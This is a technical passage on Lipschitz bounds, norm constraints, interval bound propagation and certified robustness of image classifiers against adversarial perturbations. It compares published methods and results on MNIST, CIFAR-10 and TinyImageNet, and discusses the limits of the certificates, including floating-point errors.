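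Liang and Huang then measured networks made robust by three versions of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images and is the most direct way to improve its accuracy under attack. The L-infinity norms of these networks' layers were comparable to those of ordinary networks or larger. They were especially large for ResNet-18 and SENet-18, although the adversarially trained versions of both were far more robust than the ordinary ones.

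This is good evidence that a network can resist attacks without small layer norms, but weaker evidence about the network's Lipschitz constant. If batch normalisation follows a convolution, doubling the convolution's weights also doubles the standard deviation that the normalisation divides by, so the two layers together compute practically the same function. The norm of the convolution alone is therefore a poor measure of how sensitive the pair is.

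### Two theoretical objections and a reply

Liang and Huang also give two proofs that small norms are unnecessary. The first uses a network with huge layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of 0, like the earlier example with ReLU(1000x). Two successive layers have diagonal weight matrices, such as diag(1000, 0) and diag(0, 1000), so no signal gets through. The path-sum bound K3 is also 0, because no path has a non-zero weight in both layers. The example therefore shows that the product bound can be loose, but doesn't show this for every bound computed from absolute weights.

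Their second proof concerns robust classifiers. If any two images from different classes are more than 2ε apart, the regions within ε of each class do not overlap, so a continuous function can equal 1 on the first region, 2 on the second, and so on. A large enough network can approximate this function to within 0.1, and rounding the network's output gives the correct label for every image, even after any change of size up to ε.

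Liang and Huang make the Lipschitz constant of this classifier as large as they like by adding two more regions outside the range of valid pixel values. The network must output about −1.1 in one and about 0.1 in the other. As the gap between the regions shrinks, the slope across it grows without limit, but no real image is near the gap.

The construction shows that a robust classifier can have a large constant, but not that it needs one. For two classes A and B that are more than 2ε apart, consider the function

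f(x) = ½ · (distance from x to B − distance from x to A).

Moving an image changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Since f is greater than ε at images in A and less than −ε at images in B, changing any of these images by up to ε cannot alter the sign of f. A perfectly robust classifier with a small Lipschitz constant therefore exists under the same assumption, for any norm.

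Liang and Huang warn that a small global constant may reduce accuracy, because a function with constant 1 can't fit 1/x between ½ and 1, where the slope reaches −4. This matters when a network has to predict exact values. In classification, the label depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 4 reduces the constant without changing any label.

Accuracy under attack also shows only how often particular attacks failed, and a better attack may succeed. A Lipschitz bound is meant to prove robustness against all attacks, but the product bound can do this only if it is small compared with the lead of the winning label. For ordinary networks trained with norm decay, it is far too large.

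### A case where the limit helped

Zhu and colleagues obtained much better results with L-infinity limits, but for an unusual kind of network. Their polynomial networks have no activation functions. A network of degree k applies k linear maps U₁, …, U_k to the image, multiplies the results point by point, and applies a final linear map C. If no input value exceeds 1 in magnitude, the rule for products gives the Lipschitz bound

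k · ‖C‖_∞ · ‖U₁‖_∞ · … · ‖U_k‖_∞.

To enforce the limit, they replace each row that exceeds it with the nearest row, in Euclidean distance, whose L1 norm is within the limit. For a convolution, a row consists of all the weights that lead to one output channel. With a limit of 2, a row with the weights 3 and 1 becomes 2 and 0, while the rescaling used by Gouk and colleagues would give 1.5 and 0.5. Unlike that rescaling, this method also leaves rows within the limit unchanged when another row in the same layer exceeds it.

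The table shows accuracy in per cent for convolutional networks of degree 4. The first attack changes every pixel value by 0.1 in a single step, and the second uses 20 small steps to change each value by up to 0.3.

| | Fashion-MNIST, no limit | With limit | CIFAR-10, no limit | With limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.4 | 86.4 | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| One step, 0.1 | 10.8 | 48.2 | 6.0 | 15.1 |
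| 20 steps, 0.3 | 1.8 | 28.9 | 0.4 | 11.7 |

The limit also helped when combined with adversarial training, raising a degree-10 network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 35.6 to 42.2 per cent on a collection of handwritten characters. Limits near 1 gave the best accuracy under attack. If every matrix has a norm of at most 1, the formula gives a degree-4 network a bound of 4, many orders of magnitude below the values for VGG19.

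Some of the measured robustness may come from weak attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, the limited degree-10 network kept 44.7 per cent accuracy under the one-step attack and 47.9 per cent under a 20-step attack of the same size. Twenty steps should reduce accuracy at least as much as one, so the longer attack probably missed some adversarial images. Zhu and colleagues do report the same pattern for other attacks.

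Their results do not directly contradict those of Liang and Huang. The two groups used different networks, attacks and ways of controlling the norms, and any of these could explain why their results differ.

### Training against the product bound

Kuang and colleagues argue that the product bound is loose partly because nobody trains the network to make it tight. A large network can compute nearly the same function with many different weights, so training can find weights that give a small bound. They add μ times the product bound to the training loss. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by the ratio of the current bound to the target, which strengthens the penalty if the bound is above the target and weakens it if the bound is below. They use L2 norms throughout.

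They also replace ReLU by an activation that turns each number t into the pair (cos t, sin t). As t changes, the pair moves along a circle at the same speed, so the activation never enlarges an L2 difference and preserves very small ones. It never switches a signal off, as ReLU does. It also makes biases unnecessary, because

w · sin(t + b) = (w sin b) · cos t + (w cos b) · sin t.

Two neurons that cancel because of their biases now cancel in the weights, so the norm can reflect the cancellation. Each neuron also has an adjustable scale λ, which changes the pair to (λ cos(t/λ), λ sin(t/λ)) without affecting the bound.

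The test used small fully connected networks to classify MNIST digits under ten target bounds from 10 to 100. The competitors included four specialised designs that satisfy the target by construction. The table gives the training loss, in millionths, for the two strongest of these and for both networks trained against the product bound.

| Target bound | Sandwich | CPL | ReLU, product bound | Sine–cosine, product bound |
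|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 440 | 305 | 3,300 | 548 |
| 16.7 | 41.7 | 31.6 | 322 | 36.6 |
| 21.5 | 9.85 | 12.5 | 83.9 | 8.97 |
| 46.4 | 0.802 | 3.60 | 0.928 | 0.207 |
| 100 | 0.0209 | 0.293 | 0.0152 | 0.0084 |

The sine–cosine network had the lowest loss at the seven largest targets, and CPL had the lowest at the other three. At the three largest targets, even the ReLU network beat all four specialised designs, so the product bound is competitive there without a new activation. At a target of 10, the sine–cosine network's loss was one sixth of the ReLU network's, and the activation accounted for most of the difference.

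Every method classified between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent of the test digits correctly at every target, and lower training losses did not lead to better classification. A lower loss mainly means that the network separates the correct label from the others by a wider margin on the training images.

Kuang and colleagues found a clearer advantage with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a few numbers and reconstruct it. They required a Lipschitz bound of 1 in a version of the L2 norm adjusted during training. With each digit image compressed to 16 numbers, the sine–cosine network had a mean squared error of 0.0227 per pixel, compared with 0.0273 for principal component analysis, the best linear method, and 0.0283 for the ReLU network trained in the same way. None of the other network designs did noticeably better than principal component analysis.

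The method should also work with L1 norms of kernels for p = ∞, though with some loss. In that norm, a small change in t changes the pair by a factor of max(|sin t|, |cos t|), which lies between 0.71 and 1. The activation therefore still has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it can shrink small differences instead of preserving them. For p = 1 the factor can reach √2, so the bound would need a factor of √2 for every activation step.

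### Norm control or architecture

Liang and Huang point out that many networks with small Lipschitz bounds also have unusual activations or layers, so their robustness may not come from the norms. They left such designs out of their experiments, which isolates the effect of norm control, but only in ordinary ReLU networks. Kuang and colleagues trained both ReLU and sine–cosine networks with the same rule, so they could measure the effect of the activation.

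The function |x| shows why the activation matters for p = ∞. It has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slopes are −1 and 1, so a ReLU network needs a path-sum bound of at least 2 to represent it. A network with MaxMin, an activation that sorts its inputs in pairs, can represent it with a bound of 1. The first layer outputs x and −x, MaxMin sorts them, and the last layer keeps the larger, and each of these steps has an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1.

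Even MaxMin may not make a norm-limited network expressive enough. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) uses Boolean functions to show that standard networks with limited layer norms are inherently limited in what they can express for L-infinity robustness. A strict limit on L1 norms may therefore reduce an ordinary network's accuracy in a way that better training can't fix. For L2 robustness, experiments suggest that standard networks may be expressive enough, but this hasn't been proved.

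Recent training methods mostly control quantities other than the filters' L1 norms. The optimisers in *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) limit a chosen operator norm of each layer's weights, usually a rescaled spectral norm. For the input and output layers, they can instead limit the root mean square of each column or row, which is closer to the L1 bound's row sums but uses squares instead of absolute values. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) constrains the weight norms of transformers. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, use semidefinite conditions and report tighter bounds with competitive accuracy on datasets up to the size of ImageNet. According to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a decade of work on layers with built-in Lipschitz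 bounds has narrowed the gap between the robustness measured using attacks and the robustness guaranteed by a network's design.

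## Certificates: what the bound proves about a classifier

To turn a Lipschitz bound into a guarantee about a label, we compare it with the classifier's scores. Suppose that a network gives an image x the scores f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, and that class c has the highest score. Its lead over a rival class j is

mⱼ(x) = f_c(x) − fⱼ(x).

Let Lⱼ be a Lipschitz bound for this difference. Changing the image by δ reduces the lead by at most Lⱼ · ‖δ‖, so class c stays ahead of class j as long as ‖δ‖ is less than mⱼ(x)/Lⱼ. The smallest of these ratios over all rivals is the image's certified radius. No change smaller than this radius can alter the label.

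With a lead of 5 and an L-infinity bound of 1,000, the radius is 0.005. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, that is 1.3 grey levels on the 8-bit scale. Researchers often test classifiers on small colour photographs at a radius of 8/255. With a lead of 5, the bound has to be below about 160 to cover that radius.

The bounds for ordinary trained networks are much larger. For network B, one of Pintore and Després's digit classifiers, the smallest published L-infinity bound was 33,280. The bound doubles for a difference of two scores, so a lead of 5 certifies a radius of 0.000075, about a fiftieth of a grey level. The usual test radii for handwritten digits are 0.1 and 0.3.

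### Bounding the difference directly

The factor of 2 is necessary if we know only that each score has the Lipschitz bound L, since one score could fall while the other rises. Luo and colleagues give the general formula for a network whose whole list of scores has the bound L in the Lp norm:

certified radius = lead / (2^(1 − 1/p) · L).

The factor in front of L is 2 for p = ∞, √2 for p = 2 and 1 for p = 1. For p = 2, Serrurier and colleagues use 2 instead of √2 because they bound each score separately, which allows the full list of scores to change more.

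We can usually get a tighter bound by subtracting the two scores first. For example, suppose the last layer computes both scores from the same two hidden values, with weights (3, 2) for one and (3, 1) for the other. The L1 norms are 5 and 4, so adding them gives a factor of 9. But the difference of the scores has weights (0, 1), whose L1 norm is 1, so the certified radius is nine times as large. By the triangle inequality, subtracting first never gives a larger bound. It requires one bound for each pair of classes, or 45 for ten classes, and we can reuse these for every image.

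After that, certifying an image means comparing each lead with its bound, which takes a single pass through the network, as Brau and colleagues point out. Any valid Lipschitz bound works, including one from a semidefinite program.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation starts from one image and pushes a box of possible inputs through the network. Each pixel gets an interval with the actual value at its centre and a half-width of e. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe the rule for a linear layer with weights W and bias b: a box with centre c and half-widths r becomes a box with

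centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r.

As with the linear classifier, the absolute values account for the worst case. If all half-widths are e, a convolution therefore gives output channel i the half-width

e · (‖kᵢ₁‖₁ + ‖kᵢ₂‖₁ + …),

which is e times a row sum of the norm matrix. Further linear layers multiply by their own absolute weights. If there were no activations, the half-widths at the output would be e times the row sums of the product of the norm matrices, and the largest would be e times the path-sum bound. Interval propagation is the L1 calculation carried out around a particular image.

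The image matters because we apply ReLU to both ends of each interval. An interval from −1.5 to 0.3 becomes one from 0 to 0.3. An interval entirely below 0 becomes the single value 0, so no route through that neuron affects the rest of the calculation.

The interval method certifies every image that the path-sum bound certifies, and sometimes more. To prove this, we follow the distance from a neuron's actual value to each end of its interval. A linear layer multiplies these distances by at most the absolute values of its weights, and ReLU never increases them. The lower end of the lead's interval is therefore at least the actual lead minus e times the path-sum bound.

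For example, suppose a network applies the kernel (1, 1, −1), then ReLU, then the same kernel again, and one output value is the lead of the top class. The input is (0.9, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9), with e = 0.3. The L1 norm of the kernel is 3, so every half-width after the first convolution is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9.

| Step | Actual values | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | −0.6, 0.9, 1.5 | [−1.5, 0.3], [0, 1.8], [0.6, 2.4] |
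| ReLU | 0, 0.9, 1.5 | [0, 0.3], [0, 1.8], [0.6, 2.4] |
| Lead | 2.4 | [0.3, 4.2] |

The lead stays above 0, so the interval method certifies the label for changes of up to 0.3. The global L1 bound is 3 · 3 = 9, which guarantees only a lead of at least 2.4 − 9 · 0.3 = −0.3, so it does not certify the label at this radius.

Repeating the calculation for other values of e gives these radii:

| Method | Certified radius |
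|---|---|
| L1 bound of 9 | 0.27 |
| Exact global constant of 7 | 0.34 |
| Interval propagation | 0.35 |
| True radius | 0.43 |

Intervals certify a larger radius here than even the exact global constant does, because one of the three neurons is inactive for this input. This radius is still smaller than the true one because intervals treat the three hidden values as independent, although they depend on the same pixels. We can also restrict the box to valid pixel values, from 0 to 1, which raises the guaranteed lead at e = 0.3 from 0.3 to 0.4.

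### How tight the intervals are in deep networks

Mao and colleagues measure how loose interval propagation is by a ratio they call tightness, the half-width of the smallest box that contains all possible outputs divided by the half-width that interval propagation computes layer by layer. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact. For the ten successive convolutions with (1, 1, −1) discussed earlier, the tightness is 3,839/59,049, or 0.065.

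The bound is similarly loose for random networks. With Gaussian weights and no activations, a two-layer network with 500 hidden neurons has a tightness of about 0.056, and tightness falls exponentially with depth. Rescaling the weights doesn't improve tightness because it changes both boxes by the same factor.

Training can change this greatly. Mao and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and with two methods based on intervals. Interval training minimises the loss at the worst point of the output box. SABR, a compromise between interval and adversarial training, passes only a smaller box around an attacked image through the network. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network provably labels correctly everywhere within the radius, both in per cent.

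| Training | Radius | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2/255 | 81.2 | 0.001 | – |
| SABR | 2/255 | 75.6 | 0.182 | 57.7 |
| Interval | 2/255 | 63.0 | 0.803 | 51.3 |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 69.3 | 0.007 | – |
| SABR | 8/255 | 48.2 | 0.950 | 31.2 |
| Interval | 8/255 | 42.2 | 0.977 | 31.0 |

For very small boxes, the intervals are about a thousand times too wide in the network adversarially trained at 2/255, but only 2 per cent too wide in the one interval-trained at 8/255. The L1 calculation can therefore be almost exact in a network trained for this purpose.

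Making a network's intervals tighter reduces its accuracy because it restricts the weights. In a two-layer linear network, intervals are exact only if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all routes connecting them have the same sign. If no weight is 0, we can then freely choose at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined d×d matrix, or 199 of 10,000 for d = 100, so the network can represent far fewer functions.

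A good certificate also doesn't require high tightness. At 2/255, SABR certified more images than interval training, even though its tightness was much lower. This is possible because Mao and colleagues certified the finished networks with a slower, more precise program. When simple bounds fail, the program splits the problem into cases.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

Most recent methods mix interval bounds with adversarial training. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which trains a student network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images while keeping the student's interval bounds small. The table compares AD-CERT with pure interval training and with SortNet, a network whose L-infinity Lipschitz constant is at most 1 by design. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images,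 then certified accuracy, in per cent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Data and radius | Interval training | AD-CERT | SortNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.25 / 98.53 | 99.01 / 98.14 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.85 / 93.98 | 98.46 / 93.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 79.21 / 65.08 | 67.72 / 56.94 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 54.84 / 40.39 |
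| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 40.06 / 28.19 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Certification works well for handwritten digits but still loses accuracy on photographs. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best method in the table, SortNet (2022), certifies two images in five and mislabels almost half of the unaltered ones. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" in this setting.

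Small differences between the interval-based methods may come from tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched systematically for good settings for four such methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. On TinyImageNet, this raised both accuracies of MTL-IBP by about 2 percentage points, while AD-CERT's lead over the earlier MTL-IBP result in certified accuracy is only about half a point. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, all four methods performed similarly, including the oldest, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

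They also criticise the common practice of choosing settings on the test images. When they used separate validation images for CIFAR-10, the trade-offs between the two accuracies were always worse. Many published figures are therefore probably somewhat too high.

### Why limiting row sums is not enough

SortNet came out of a proof that ordinary layers with bounded L1 norms can't give good L-infinity certificates on some very simple data. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* considers networks in which every row of weights has an L1 norm of at most 1 and every activation is a 1-Lipschitz function of a single number.

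Suppose there are d inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" if at least one input is 1. The function "largest input" separates the two classes and has an L-infinity constant of 1, so a certified radius of ½ is possible. In the norm-limited network, start with all inputs at 0 and switch on each of the d inputs in turn, leaving the others at 0. Each switch changes a first-layer neuron by at most the absolute value of its weight for that input. The absolute values of the neuron's weights add up to at most 1, so the sizes of its d changes do too. The same is true in later layers, because their row sums are also at most 1.

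The d changes in each of the two scores therefore add up to at most 1, and the changes in their difference add up to at most 2. If the correct label leads by at least m on all these inputs, each switch must change the difference by at least 2m. So 2md ≤ 2, which means that m is at most 1/d and the certified radius is at most 1/(2d). For 100 inputs, the radius is at most 0.005 instead of 0.5. The paper proves the same limit for every rule that depends only on how many inputs are 1, except those that always give the same label.

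The proof limits what this certificate can guarantee, not how robust a network can be. An ordinary ReLU network can compute the largest input exactly and have a true radius of ½. If we rescale its layers until every row sum is at most 1, the labels stay the same, but the leads become so small that the certificate can guarantee only a tiny radius. The paper notes that bounding the Lipschitz constant more carefully may avoid this limit but would make certification slower.

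SortNet avoids it by changing the neuron. Each neuron sorts its inputs by size before multiplying them by weights whose L1 norm is at most 1. Sorting has an L-infinity Lipschitz constant of 1. With the weights (1, 0, 0, …), the neuron outputs its largest input. MaxMin networks, which sort values only in pairs, can also compute the maximum, but they need more layers as the number of inputs grows. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the paper lists a certified accuracy of 2.0 per cent for a MaxMin network and 93.40 per cent for SortNet. The best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 comes from a SortNet made of six fully connected layers, not from a convolutional network.

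*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that, for some one-dimensional datasets of just three points, interval propagation can't completely certify any ReLU network. Suppose the points are at −1, 0 and 1, and the middle one has a different label from the other two. The best possible radius is ½. If the correct label leads by at least m at every point, the outer label's lead over the middle one must fall by at least 2m and then rise by at least 2m, so the slopes of this lead differ by at least 4m. In a ReLU network, the path-sum bound is at least as large as this difference, so it can't certify a radius above ¼ for all three points.

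This limit doesn't apply to all fast methods. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that for every convex piecewise-linear function of one variable, such as |x|, some methods that bound each neuron by sloping lines instead of a fixed interval can analyse a suitable network exactly. Mao and colleagues also cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that interval-certifiable ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like. But such networks may be hard to find by training.

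### Certified and attacked accuracy

True robustness is at least the certified accuracy and at most the attacked accuracy, which is the measure used in the training experiments. Certified accuracy can underestimate robustness because the method may fail to prove that a safe image is safe.

Melis and colleagues report attacked and certified accuracy for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Their AD-CERT network has an attacked accuracy of 36.69 per cent and a certified accuracy of 35.84, so its true robust accuracy lies between two figures less than one point apart. Its teacher reaches 41.99 per cent under attack, but its certified accuracy is about 0. They base that figure on the first ten images, none of which the verification program could certify within the limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Nobody has proved that the teacher is more robust than the AD-CERT network, though it may well be.

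### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only changes within its radius, measured in its own norm. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at a sharp edge white, which is a change of 1 in the L-infinity norm. That is about 32 times 8/255, although the picture looks the same. Rotations and changes in lighting can also easily exceed the radius.

Certificates in different norms are hard to compare. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled L2-certified networks to between one and two billion parameters on ImageNet and reported results for a radius of 1. An L2 radius of 1 covers an equal change to every value in a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph only if that change is less than 1/388, or two-thirds of a grey level.

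The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified L2 certifier on three image classifiers. For normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none for ordinary test images at the usual radii.

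An attacker who controls the weights can do much more damage. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST classifier and cancelled it with another bias in the output layer. Biases do not affect the Lipschitz bound, so it stayed the same. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but the large numbers caused large rounding errors. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and for 24 of them Murray found another image within the radius that received a different label. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 370 false certificates, 7.9 per cent of those issued.

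A larger Lipschitz bound can't fix this, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray separately bounds the rounding error for all inputs within the radius and requires the lead to exceed the sum of this error and the change allowed by the Lipschitz bound. On four of the five image and tabular datasets tested, this reduced certified accuracy only slightly. The certifier must also avoid rounding the Lipschitz bound down, which it can do for L1 norms by rounding up every sum and product of absolute weights.
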